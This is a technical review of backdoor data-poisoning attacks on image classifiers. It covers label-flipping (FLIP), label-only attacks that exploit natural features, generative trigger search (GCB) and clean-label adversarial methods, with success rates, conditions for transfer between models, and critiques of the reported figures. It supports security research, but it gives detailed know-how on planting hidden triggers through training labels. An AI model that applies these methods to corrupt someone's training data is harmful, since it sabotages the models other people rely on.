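With the corner patches, 300 wrong labels (0.6% of the training set) were enough for a 95.3% success rate, and clean accuracy fell by 0.49 points. Even if the whole drop came from trucks, it would amount to about 5% of them, so the patches must cause nearly all the wrong answers. When Dey and Islam repeated the wave attack with 1,500 flips, their results were within a point of the published figures.

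The pixel trigger does poorly in the same comparison. At 1,000 flips, clean accuracy fell 2.57 points, from 92.57% to 90.00%. If that loss fell entirely on trucks, it would equal roughly 26% of them, which is more than the 21.2% success rate. At 1,500 flips, the estimated loss is about 37% of trucks and the success rate is 29.9%. These estimates are somewhat too high because some flips land outside the truck class, but the lost accuracy could still explain most of the success rate without any effect from the trigger. The flips seem to have damaged the truck class without creating a backdoor. Jha and colleagues describe the pixel trigger as the one case where FLIP fails to find a strong attack, and note that it changes the image least.

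They also tested a simpler way of choosing images, which ranks trucks by their inner product with the trigger (the sum of the two images' pixel-by-pixel products) and relabels those that most resemble the wave. With 1,000 flips, its success rate was 17.9%, barely above the 16.2% for random flips. It needed 5,000 flips, the entire truck class, to reach 94.8%.

The clearest evidence that FLIP creates a real backdoor comes from a version in which Jha and colleagues used all nine classes other than deer as source classes and trained the surrogates on triggered images from each. The victim classified 88.9% of triggered test images as "deer" with 1,000 flips and 95.6% with 1,500. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.59 points at 1,000 flips, whereas it would have collapsed if the victim had also classified those images as "deer" without the trigger. The inner-product ranking reached a success rate of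 2.7% with the same number of flips. Raising it to 20,000 flips increased the success rate to 91.1% but reduced clean accuracy to 56.53%.

Results on other networks and datasets, all with the wave trigger and one source class, are more mixed.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, 0 → 1,000 flips | Success at 500 | Success at 1,000 | Success at 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.09% → 92.73% | 49.0% | 81.2% | 82.4% |
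| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 93.00% → 91.11% | 21.4% | 48.0% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 78.96% → 77.61% | 45.4% | 82.2% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 82.67% → 81.25% | 35.8% | 81.9% | 95.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 61.61% → 61.45% | 56.0% | 51.8% or 56.0% | 57.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack's success with 1,000 flipped labels falls as the networks get bigger. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and VGG-19 about 144 million. The three networks also differ in other ways, so size may not be the reason.

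In the CIFAR-100 attack, Jha and colleagues used a group of five classes as the source ("large man-made outdoor things") and another as the target ("fruit and vegetables"). Each class has 500 images, so this gave them 2,500 source images.

Tiny-ImageNet is the hardest result to interpret. The paper gives two different success rates for 1,000 flips, but by either figure success stops growing after 500 flips, the number of images in the source class, tarantulas. Perhaps the attacker runs out of useful tarantulas to relabel as American alligators. Clean accuracy doesn't show whether the model learned a backdoor or just got worse at recognizing tarantulas, because with 200 classes, misclassifying every tarantula would lower it by at most half a percentage point. Jha and colleagues give no random-flip baseline for this dataset, so it is unclear how much of the 57% success rate depends on the trigger.

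### When the attacker knows less

The victim's starting parameters and batch order matter very little. Labels from a single surrogate, trained from one random start, still had a 98.0% success rate at 1,000 flips. The surrogate does need some training, since labels that Jha and colleagues matched to an untrained network with random parameters reached only 12.1%, no better than random flips. One pass through the data raised this to 85.0% and five passes to 98.0%. With 250 flips or fewer, a surrogate trained for one pass did better than one trained for 20.

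The network design matters less than one might expect, at least among similar designs. The table shows success rates for the wave trigger on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 and 1,500 flips.

| Surrogate → victim | 1,000 flips | 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 → ResNet-32 | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-18 → ResNet-32 | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-18 → ResNet-18 | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-32 → ResNet-18 | 86.9% | 98.0% |
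| VGG-19 → VGG-19 | 48.0% | 69.5% |
| ResNet-32 → VGG-19 | 47.5% | 63.0% |

Against ResNet-18, labels designed on the smaller ResNet-32 worked better than labels designed on ResNet-18 itself. So the weaker result for ResNet-18 in the main experiments was at least partly due to the surrogates rather than to resistance in the victim. Against VGG-19, by contrast, labels from either surrogate worked about equally well at 1,000 flips.

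Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter steps, did little harm to the attack. When the surrogates used plain stochastic gradient descent and the victim used Adam, the success rate on ResNet-32 was 97.5% at 1,000 flips. Changing both the optimiser and the network, from ResNet-32 surrogates to a ResNet-18 victim trained with Adam, gave a success rate of 99.2%.

The most extreme mismatch involved a vision transformer, whose internal structure is quite different from that of the ResNet-32 surrogates used to choose the flips. The victim started from a transformer already trained on ImageNet and fitted only its final layer to the attacker's labels. The attack's success rate was 31.1% with 1,000 flips and 40.2% with 1,500. Jha and colleagues call this attack "quite strong", which is generous because the trigger failed more often than it worked. The result is still notable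 because the transformer's internal features were fixed before the attack, so the flips could link the trigger to the target class only through the final layer. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower success rate with mismatched designs, 3.4% on a vision transformer.

The most important assumption is that the attacker has access to the training images. Jha and colleagues gave the attacker a random subset of CIFAR-10 and trained the victim model on the full dataset.

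| Share of training data the attacker has | 300 flips | 1,000 flips | 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2% | 15.7% | 21.8% |
| 40% | 28.7% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| 60% | 45.8% | 85.5% | 92.4% |
| 80% | 42.5% | 96.6% | 98.5% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

With 20% of the data, the success rate at 1,000 flips is about the same as with random flips. Clean accuracy fell by 1.69 points, equivalent to roughly 17% of trucks, so there is no sign of a backdoor. Part of the reason may be that a fifth of CIFAR-10 contains about 1,000 trucks, so an attacker who flips 1,000 truck labels has to relabel nearly all of them and cannot be selective. That can't be the full explanation, because an attacker with 300 flips could still choose among those trucks and reached a success rate of only 7.2%.

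This is a serious obstacle for a group of dishonest annotators, who would need to handle roughly half of the dataset before FLIP became reliable. However, the experiment limits both the labels the attacker can change and the images available for training surrogates. Jha and colleagues did not test an attacker who labels a fifth of a public dataset but downloads the rest of the images to train surrogates.

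### How clean images can carry a trigger they do not contain

The gradient of the training loss shows how much power the labels have. When $L$ is the negative log-probability loss, extended to soft labels, one image contributes

$$\nabla_\theta L_i = J_i^\top \big(f_\theta(x_i) - \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the vector of class probabilities that the network outputs. The matrix $J_i$ records how each of the network's own logits for image $x_i$ would change if each parameter changed slightly. The attacker can't alter $J_i$, because it depends only on the image and the current parameters. The label sets the weights with which the rows of $J_i$ enter the gradient. Summed over a batch, the clean images supply a large stock of directions in parameter space, and whoever controls the labels chooses how to combine them. The attacker's hope is that some combination comes close to the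 direction that triggered images would have produced.

The same formula gives the effect of a single flip. Let $d$ be the vector with 1 for "deer", −1 for "truck" and 0 elsewhere. Changing the label of $x_i$ from "truck" to "deer" alters the next training step so that, on any other image $x'$, the network's preference for "deer" over "truck" shifts by approximately

$$\frac{\eta}{|B|}\; d^\top J(x')\, J_i^\top d$$

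For a good flip, this number is large when $x'$ is a truck with the trigger and small when $x'$ is an ordinary truck. The relabelled image doesn't need to contain the trigger, as long as the model's output on it depends on some of the same parameters as its output on triggered images.

For a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, the expression reduces to $2\eta/|B|$ times the inner product of $x_i$ and $x'$. Adding a trigger pattern $t$ to $x'$ then changes this value in proportion to the inner product of $x_i$ and $t$. The best images to relabel would therefore be those with the largest inner product with the trigger, which is the ranking that gave 17.9% on ResNet-32. In a deep network, the earlier layers transform the pixels first, so two images can affect the same parameters without looking alike. This also fits the failure of the untrained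 surrogate, whose layers had not learned useful features.

Jha and colleagues tracked the gradients while optimising the soft labels. They compared the gradient from clean images with the attacker's labels to the gradients from the same images with their true labels and from the surrogate's poisoned batch. At first, the attacker's gradient pointed in almost the same direction as the true-label gradient. After about 200 batches, slightly less than one pass through the data, it switched abruptly towards the poisoned gradient, and the matching loss dropped at the same time. Labels on clean images can therefore reproduce much of the effect that triggered images have on the gradient.

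*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025), from a separate line of work, supports this. It describes an attacker who intercepts the data at each training round and changes some of the labels. In one version, the attacker picks a set of parameters in advance and chooses labels that push every update towards them. The attack uses no trigger, and choosing new labels at every round gives the attacker far more control than a FLIP attacker, who must choose all the labels before training begins.

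Jha and colleagues also looked at the network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes for an image just before the final classification. They projected these lists onto two dimensions and found that the relabelled images began to merge with the target class. Because the merging is incomplete, one statistical filter, SPECTRE, can still find most of the relabelled images.

This analysis does not explain several of the steps needed to produce a working backdoor. Jha and colleagues measured gradients for the full set of soft labels, in which every image can have a slightly altered label. The attack, however, restores the true label on 98% of the images and rounds each remaining soft label to a single class. They did not measure how closely the gradient from these rounded labels follows the poisoned one.

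The single-step comparison also starts both steps from the same parameters, whereas the victim starts from its own random parameters and soon reaches values that no surrogate visited. The backdoor appears anyway, even in networks of another design, which led Jha and colleagues to suggest "an intrinsic relationship between certain flipped images and the trigger". They don't identify that relationship. They show the sixteen highest-scoring trucks but don't name any feature the trucks share.

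Researchers have found a similar gap with subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up another model's preferences by training on that model's outputs about unrelated subjects. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives the transfer for a single training step when both models start from the same parameters, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that it also occurs between models with different starting parameters and architectures.

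## Relabelling images that already share a feature

A FLIP attacker chooses a trigger and then needs surrogate models to work out which labels to change. Other label-only attackers choose a feature that some clean training images already have, such as an unusual background colour or two objects side by side, and give those images the target label. The training data then contains the trigger even though nobody edited an image, so the victim model can learn it much as it would learn the bright pixel in *BadNets*. At test time, the attacker adds the feature to a new image or uses an image that already has it. The attacker has less choice of trigger, because enough training images must already contain it.

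*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) called triggers of this kind "semantic backdoors". In its setting, many participants train a model jointly, and one of them is the attacker. The CIFAR images include 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of vertically striped walls, and each of these features served as a trigger. An unedited photograph of a green car activates the backdoor, so the attacker needs no access to the image at test time. Unlike a hired annotator, however, this attacker trained a local copy of the model and could supply extra images.

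Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, looked for ready-made triggers in existing photo collections to get training data for research on physical triggers without photographing thousands of scenes. If a collection has enough pictures of tables with a pencil on them, relabelling those pictures as "chair" makes the pencil a trigger. To find such cases, they counted how many photographs showed each pair of objects together. Objects that often appeared with many others, such as jeans or wheels, became candidate triggers. For each candidate, they then picked classes that seldom appear together, so that a model would not mistake another object for the trigger.

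Wenger and colleagues trained models on ten classes from the Open Images collection, with 20% of the training data relabelled. The models assigned 68% of photographs containing the trigger object to the target class. Clean accuracy, measured only on photographs without the trigger object, was 72%, against 79% without a backdoor, so the attack also caused errors on images it was not meant to affect. When the researchers skipped the step that separates the classes, clean accuracy fell to 58%.

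### Combinations of objects

A multi-label classifier outputs every category of object it detects in an image, so each training image's annotation is a list of zeros and ones, one per category. *Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) used a combination of categories as the trigger. The attacker in the paper is a labelling company that doesn't know the victim's network design and can change only the annotations.

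The attacker first has to pick a combination. COCO, a collection of about 122,000 everyday photographs, has 80 categories and therefore $2^{80}$ possible combinations, but no photograph contains more than 18 categories. The attacker discards long combinations, keeps those that occur in a suitable share of the images, and chooses the one that would do the most harm. An attacker who wants to harm a self-driving car might choose a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. The attacker then finds every training image with the full combination and edits its annotation in one of three ways:

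- To make an object disappear, the attacker deletes a category that is in the picture, such as "traffic light".
- To make an object appear, the attacker adds a category that is not in the picture, such as "truck".
- To make the model misclassify an object, the attacker deletes one category and adds another.

Chen and colleagues recommend deleting the category least related to the rest of the combination and adding the category most related to the combination, because those errors look most like honest mistakes.

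Most of their experiments trained the model to miss an object that was in the image. On VOC 2007 and VOC 2012, two smaller collections with 20 categories, the trigger was a person together with a car, the model was meant to miss the car, and the poisoning rate was 5%. On COCO, the trigger was a person, a car and a traffic light together, the model was meant to miss the traffic light, and the rate was 1.5%. They attacked two kinds of network. ML-Decoder uses attention to locate each object, and ML-GCN uses a graph of which labels tend to occur together. They measured accuracy by mean average precision, which scores how well the model detects each category and averages the scores over all categories.

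| Dataset and network | Mean average precision, clean → backdoored | Clean model's error on trigger images | Success, model the owner would keep | Highest success during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007, ML-Decoder | 95.2 → 93.7 | 9.4% | 88.1% | 91.0% |
| VOC 2007, ML-GCN | 90.8 → 89.9 | 23.6% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| VOC 2012, ML-Decoder | 95.0 → 93.5 | 10.4% | 85.5% | 91.9% |
| VOC 2012, ML-GCN | 90.1 → 89.2 | 27.8% | 85.0% | 98.0% |
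| COCO, ML-Decoder | 90.0 → 89.5 | 9.6% | 89.1% | 95.0% |
| COCO, ML-GCN | 82.6 → 82.3 | 36.6% | 96.1% | 98.2% |

The 98% success rate in the paper's abstract is the highest that any model reached at any point in training. An owner would normally keep the version of a model with the best accuracy, and the success rates for those versions range from 85.0% to 96.1%. Even a clean model misses the object in 9% to 37% of the trigger images, so Chen and colleagues calculated the success rates only on images that the clean model got right.

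With 280 relabelled COCO images in each case, the attack succeeded less often as the combination grew from two categories to six. Images that contain only part of the combination keep their correct annotations, and a longer combination has more of these partial matches, which train the model to give the correct answer.

The VOC attack may not require the model to learn a combination. After the relabelling, no training photograph is annotated with both "person" and "car". A model could therefore fit these annotations perfectly by never reporting a car when it detects a person. People often stand near cars, and the trigger is present in about 5% of the VOC images, so the backdoor also activates on ordinary photographs.

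Chen and colleagues also tested the method on text. In a collection of more than 800,000 news stories with 103 topics, they deleted one topic from the labels of stories that had a particular set of three topics. The attack succeeded 91.6% of the time at a poisoning rate of 5%. In another experiment, they pasted television sets into pictures of cars and labelled these images as containing only a television. This attack succeeded 91.8% of the time at a poisoning rate of 4%. Pasting in objects lets an attacker use an improbable combination as a trigger, but it requires adding images to the training set, so it is no longer a label-only attack.

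### A score computed from one corner

Rong, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, object that a combination of categories is not a trigger in the usual sense, because an attacker cannot add it to an arbitrary clean image. Such a combination also has no equivalent in ordinary single-label classification. They wanted a feature that some images have by chance and that an attacker could give to any other image with a small change.

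Their feature is a score computed from a small square of pixels in the bottom right corner. For an image $x$ with $C$ colour channels,

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} \langle K,\, x^{(i)} \rangle$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the corner square in channel $i$, $K$ is a grid of weights of the same size, and the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. On CIFAR-10 the square is only 3 by 3 pixels. The attacker ranks all the training images by their score and gives the highest-scoring ones the target label. The poisoning rate thus fixes the threshold $\tau$ above which an image counts as having the feature. At the standard rate of 5%, the feature is present in exactly 2,500 of the 50,000 training images. Because the score is linear and depends on so few pixels, a network should find it easy to learn.

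At test time, some images already score above $\tau$ and need no change. For the others, the attacker raises the score to $m$, the median score of the relabelled training images. The smallest change that achieves this adds the same pattern to the corner of every channel:

$$\Delta = \frac{m - g(x)}{C\,\lVert K \rVert^2}\; K$$

A cap on the total size of the change keeps it hard to see, but it also means that some images never reach $m$.

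Rong and colleagues therefore report two success rates, both on images from outside the target class. The natural success rate is the share of images already above the threshold that the model assigns to the target class. The manual success rate is the share of the remaining images that it assigns to the target class after the attacker has changed them.

| Dataset and victim model | Natural success | Manual success |
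|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two-layer network | 61.1% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformer | 62.7% | 39.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack works fairly well on images that have the feature by chance, but fails more than half the time when the attacker has to add it. At a poisoning rate of 2%, most of the manually changed images had no effect. This is a poor result for an attacker who wants to choose the input.

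These figures come from a grid $K$ with random weights. Rong and colleagues also tried learning the weights so that a smaller change would cross the threshold. They minimised $\sigma_g / \lVert K \rVert$, where $\sigma_g$ is the spread of scores over the training set. If the pixels were independent, with equal variance, every grid would give the same ratio. But neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so a grid that takes differences between neighbours produces scores with little spread. The learned grids raised manual success and lowered natural success. Rong and colleagues suggest that the learned feature is easier to add to an image but harder for the network to recognise.

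They also warn that more elaborate data augmentation, in which the owner randomly distorts training images, could disrupt the attack. A feature tied to one corner seems especially vulnerable, since mirroring an image moves that corner to the other side.

### What a natural trigger costs in accuracy

A feature found in 5% of the training images will also appear in roughly 5% of ordinary test images, and the model will misclassify most of these without the attacker doing anything further. The loss of clean accuracy is again about $\pi s$, where $\pi$ is the share of inputs with the feature and $s$ is the share of those that the model gets wrong. For the ResNet-20 attack, this is $0.05 \times 0.899$, or about 4.5 percentage points. The true loss should be closer to 4 points, because some of the affected images belong to the target class anyway and the network would have misclassified a few of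 the others. Rong and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but an owner who expected 92% accuracy might well notice 88%.

The attacker can reduce this loss only by choosing a rarer feature, which leaves fewer relabelled images for the model to learn from. Xu and colleagues call this a trade-off between stealth and potency, and they designed their attack, Generative Clean-Image Backdoors (GCB), to avoid it. To keep the loss below half a point, the attacker must choose a feature that occurs in no more than about 0.5% of the images, or 250 images on CIFAR-10. The feature must therefore be exceptionally easy to learn.

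### Letting a generator find the trigger

Xu and colleagues set three requirements for the feature. It must exist in the training images (existence). Images with it must be easy to tell apart from images without it (separability). It must be unrelated to the features that distinguish the classes (irrelevancy), or the false labels would interfere with the ordinary task.

They search for such a feature with three networks that train together. The design extends the generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones.

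- The generator $G$ takes a real image $x$, its true label $y$ and a code $c$ that is either 0 or 1, and outputs an altered image $\hat{x} = G(x, c, y)$.
- The discriminator $D$ sees an image and its label and estimates the probability that the image is real.
- The recogniser $Q$ sees a generated image and its label and tries to work out whether the code was 0 or 1.

The training objective combines their tasks:

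$$\min_{G,\,Q}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(\hat{x},y)\big)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c \mid \hat{x}, y)\big]$$

The discriminator makes the first two terms large by distinguishing real images from generated ones, and the generator works against it. The third term is small when the recogniser can recover the code from the image, and the generator and recogniser reduce it together. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the third term counts compared with realism.

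The first two terms ensure that the feature already exists in real images. Suppose the code is 1 for one generated image in a hundred. If the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones, those with code 1 must resemble some of the real images. The recogniser could detect the code from a purple grid across the picture, but the discriminator would learn to identify such images as generated, because real photographs don't have the grid.

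The third term provides separability by rewarding the generator for making the two groups of images easy to tell apart. Optimizing it raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the image.

The labels are included to enforce irrelevancy. Without them, the generator could turn every image with code 1 into a frog. Frogs exist in CIFAR-10 and are easy to recognise, but relabelling them would ruin the model's accuracy on that class. When the discriminator also receives the label "truck", it can reject a frog as fake, so the generator has to produce a difference that can occur within every class.

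On most of the datasets, the relabelled images shared a colour characteristic, sometimes combined with position or contrast, while on MNIST they shared the thickness of the digit. The attacker has little control over which feature the search finds, since changing the generator's learning rate was enough to produce a frame around the image instead of a colour shift.

Once the three networks are trained, the recogniser scores every real training image by how strongly it appears to have code 1, and the attacker gives the highest-scoring images the target label. At test time, the attacker passes an image through the generator with the code set to 1. Training the networks took at most two hours on one graphics processor.

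### Why the backdoor should work

A short inequality connects the relabelled images to the images the attacker generates later. Let $P_1$ be the distribution of real images that the recogniser selects for relabelling, and $P_T$ the distribution of triggered test images. Two quantities matter:

$$\delta = \Pr_{x \sim P_1}\big[f'(x) \neq y_{\text{target}}\big], \qquad \epsilon = \mathrm{TV}(P_T, P_1)$$

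Here $\delta$ is the victim model's failure rate on images of the relabelled kind. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of images. It follows that

$$\text{attack success rate} \ge 1 - \delta - \epsilon$$

To prove this, let $A$ be the set of images that the victim model assigns to the target class. An image drawn from $P_1$ falls in $A$ with probability $1 - \delta$. By the definition of $\epsilon$, an image drawn from $P_T$ falls in $A$ with probability at least $1 - \delta - \epsilon$. If the model assigns 97% of images of the relabelled kind to the target class and the distance $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the attack succeeds at least 92% of the time.

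The inequality holds for any victim model, but it doesn't show that either quantity is small, and it guarantees nothing about clean accuracy. There is also some reason to doubt that $\epsilon$ is small. When the researchers plotted the victim network's internal representations in two dimensions, the triggered images formed a tighter group than the relabelled training images. The researchers suggest that the generator produces a stronger version of the feature than the training set contains. If so, the two distributions differ and the bound may guarantee very little. The measured success rates are still close to 100%, possibly because a model that has learned to respond to a faint colour cast responds even more reliably to a heavy one.

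### Success rates and accuracy

Xu and colleagues tested GCB on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The attacker wanted images of every class to be classified as the target. The victim was usually PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18. On all six datasets, the success rate exceeded 90% and clean accuracy fell by at most one point. On average, a poisoning rate of 0.5% gave a success rate of 92.1% and reduced clean accuracy by 0.6 points, close to the half point expected from the rarity of the feature.

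They report that earlier label-only attacks had an average success rate of 50.9% at a poisoning rate of 10%, with a loss of 8.6 points. That average includes datasets on which the older methods failed completely. On CIFAR-10 alone, Jha and colleagues had reached 88.9% from every other class with 2% of the labels flipped and a loss of 1.59 points, though on a different network. GCB's advantage is therefore much larger on datasets such as GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

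Comparing accuracy losses by class is more revealing. For FLIP with a single source class, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 1.7 points, but accuracy on the source class fell by 13.3 points. That class accounts for most of the average loss, since it would have lost 17 points if the other nine had lost none. An owner who checks each class separately would have a good chance of noticing this. With GCB at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, no class lost more than half a point.

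The victim also learns the trigger quickly. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was close to 100% after four passes through the data, compared with 11 for *BadNets* and more than 20 for FLIP. The network design made little difference. With four designs, including a vision transformer, the success rate was above 90% on every dataset tested.

An attacker who sees only part of the data can still use this method. With access to 10% of the training images, GCB succeeded 90.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, with a loss of 0.15 points, and 68.2% of the time on CIFAR-100. FLIP reached 20.4% and 1.3% with the same access. One dishonest annotator who handles a tenth of the images could therefore carry out this attack on CIFAR-10. A small sample is probably enough to find a colour cast because it has the same meaning in every part of the dataset.

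### Removing one part at a time

Xu and colleagues tested which parts of the design matter by removing each in turn and measuring the success rate at three poisoning rates.

| Version | CIFAR-10 at 1% | at 0.5% | at 0.1% | CIFAR-100 at 1% | at 0.5% | at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.7% | 92.1% | 45.9% |
| No discriminator | 9.0% | 4.1% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
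| No recogniser term | 42.9% | 11.4% | 2.9% | 28.7% | 8.1% | 1.3% |
| No labels | 98.9% | 93.1% | 85.3% | 84.7% | 68.4% | 34.6% |

The attack fails completely without the discriminator, because the generator then produces tiny perturbations that fool the recogniser but match nothing in the real images. The victim model therefore never learns them.

Without the recogniser term there is no score for choosing images, so the researchers relabelled the darkest images in the dataset and trained a generator to darken others. Darkness is an obvious natural feature to choose by hand, but at a 1% rate the attack worked less than half the time on CIFAR-10. A different hand-picked feature might do better.

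Relabelling 50 images, a rate of 0.1%, is enough on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, where the full method succeeded only 45.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues' description of GCB as effective at rates as low as 0.1% therefore does not hold for CIFAR-100.

Without the labels, the generator often turned very different images into nearly the same picture, though removing them seems to do little harm if judged by success rate alone. An attack that replaces a truck with an unrecognisable pattern has not really made the model misread a truck. To check how much of the original content remained, a new network was trained on the generator's versions of all the images, with their true labels. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 91.2% with the full method and 14.3% with the version that omits labels, against 93.9% on untouched images.

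The 91.2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the full generator receives the true label as an input and could encode information about it in the image, for example as a slight tint for each class. The new network might then classify images by their tint rather than by the objects in them. A better check would be to have the altered images classified by people, or by a network trained only on ordinary photographs.

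### Multi-label images and other tasks

Xu and colleagues also used the two VOC collections to compare GCB with the attack by Chen and colleagues, at a poisoning rate of 5%. They averaged the older attack's results over many source classes.

| Dataset and attack | Attack success rate | Mean average precision, all classes | Average precision, source class |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007, category combinations | 87.5% ± 14.2 | 91.8 | 74.8 |
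| VOC 2007, GCB | 67.5% ± 7.2 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| VOC 2012, category combinations | 85.2% ± 13.0 | 91.3 | 72.6 |
| VOC 2012, GCB | 70.1% ± 8.5 | 93.7 | 93.4 |

The older attack has a success rate 15 to 20 points higher than GCB's, but it leaves precision on the source class about 20 points lower. The overall average mostly hides this damage because it covers 20 classes. The small losses Chen and colleagues reported are compatible with the same pattern, since a 1.5-point drop in an average over 20 categories could come from a 30-point drop in one of them. The older attack's success rate also varies widely with the class the attacker picks.

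GCB also works on tasks where the output is not a class. In one test, a network estimated the hue, saturation and brightness of CIFAR-10 images. Relabelling 1% of the images reduced the squared error between its output on triggered images and the output the attacker wanted from 0.296 to 0.029. The error on ordinary images rose only from 0.0128 to 0.0141. In a segmentation task, where the network assigns every pixel to an object, 1% poisoning reduced the attacker's error from 1.207 to 0.303.

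### What the attacker needs at test time

GCB requires little of the attacker during training, but to trigger the backdoor afterwards, the attacker has to run the generator on each image and supply its true label. This is easy for a single image prepared by hand, because the attacker can see what it shows. To alter a stream of images automatically, the attacker would need another classifier to label them first, and its mistakes would reduce the quality of the triggered images.

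The generator also changes the image as a whole, so the attacker needs access to the digital file before the model reads it. The *BadNets* attacker could stick a yellow note on a stop sign, and an attacker using object combinations could arrange a real scene, but a colour cast or a frame around the picture is harder to produce in front of someone else's camera. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) use neither the generator nor the true label. They find a pattern that many clean images share and copy it into the test image. This attack succeeded 99.7% of the time on ImageNet with 1% of the images relabelled.

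## Changing images while leaving their labels correct

An owner who patiently compares each image with its label can find the examples that a dirty-label or label-only attacker has corrupted. A clean-label attacker prevents this by altering only images that already belong to the target class, so their labels stay correct. For example, the attacker adds a trigger to some pictures of deer so that the model will learn to treat the trigger as evidence for "deer" and later classify a truck with the same trigger as a deer.

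Simply adding a trigger to images of the target class works badly. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, applied the *BadNets* patch only to CIFAR-10 images of the target class, and tried each of the ten classes as the target. Even when 1,250 of a class's 5,000 images carried the patch, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. When they also falsified the labels, about 75 patched images were enough.

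### Why a correct label makes the trigger redundant

The gradient of the training loss explains most of this failure. Let $\ell_y$ be the logit of the labelled class and $p_y$ the probability that the network gives to that class. For the negative log-probability loss,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_y} = p_y - 1$$

so a training step pushes the labelled class's logit upwards with a strength of $1 - p_y$.

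In a dirty-label attack, a network that already recognises trucks and deer well is trained on a truck with the trigger and the label "deer". It gives "deer" a probability of perhaps 0.01, so training pushes it towards "deer" with a strength of 0.99, and only the trigger separates this image from the many trucks labelled "truck". In a clean-label attack, the same network is trained on a deer with the trigger and gives "deer" a probability of 0.99. The push is now only 0.01, and it is spread across the trigger, the antlers, the legs and the forest behind. If the attacker first alters the picture so that the network's confidence in "deer" falls to 0.30, the push rises to 0.70.

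At the start of training, every image changes the network's weights a lot, because an untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1. The network can learn to rely on the trigger somewhat at this stage. But ordinary deer features appear in thousands of images and the trigger in perhaps a few dozen, so the ordinary features should soon be enough to predict the labels.

A weak link between trigger and label is not enough. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of the same work, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry point out that the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image. The trigger agrees with the rest of the image when it is on a deer in the training set, but conflicts with it when it is added to a truck. If the truck's "truck" logit is 8 higher than its "deer" logit, a trigger that adds 2 to "deer" does not change the prediction.

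### Making the image harder to recognise

Turner and colleagues tried two ways of lowering the network's confidence before adding the patch. One is an adversarial perturbation, a small change that an optimiser picks to make a classifier fail:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a surrogate model, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. Adversarial perturbations are usually used to fool a trained model at test time, but this attack uses them to make training images harder to classify while leaving their labels correct. The researchers set $\varepsilon$ to 300, measured as a Euclidean distance on pixel values from 0 to 255. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by about 5.

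The other way uses a generative adversarial network. The attacker finds codes $z_1$ and $z_2$ from which the generator $G$ approximately reproduces a target-class image and an image of another class, and then blends the codes:

$$x = G\big((1-\tau)\, z_1 + \tau\, z_2\big)$$

With $\tau = 0.2$, a frog moves a fifth of the way towards a horse and still looks like a frog.

Altering 75 images with adversarial perturbations, or 1.5% of the class, gave a success rate above 50% for half of the target classes. The patch without perturbations had no effect with fewer than 300 altered images. Clean accuracy did not visibly change unless the attacker altered all 5,000 images of the class. The model then relied so completely on the patch that it misclassified every image of the target class without it.

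These first tests used a fully visible patch and no data augmentation. When the owner augmented the data by randomly mirroring and cropping the images, a patch in one corner became almost useless. Repeating the patch in all four corners made it effective again, and augmentation then strengthened the attack, perhaps because the ordinary task became harder. With a much fainter four-corner patch, the attacker needed at least 300 altered images. The attacker could still use the full-strength patch at test time, when nobody is likely to inspect the image. Wherever the faint patch succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength patch nearly always succeeded.

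The training losses support the gradient explanation. Throughout training, the network's loss on the altered images was about as low as on clean ones, or lower. When the researchers removed the patch from the altered images, the loss stayed high. The network had learned to label these images by the patch rather than by what they showed.

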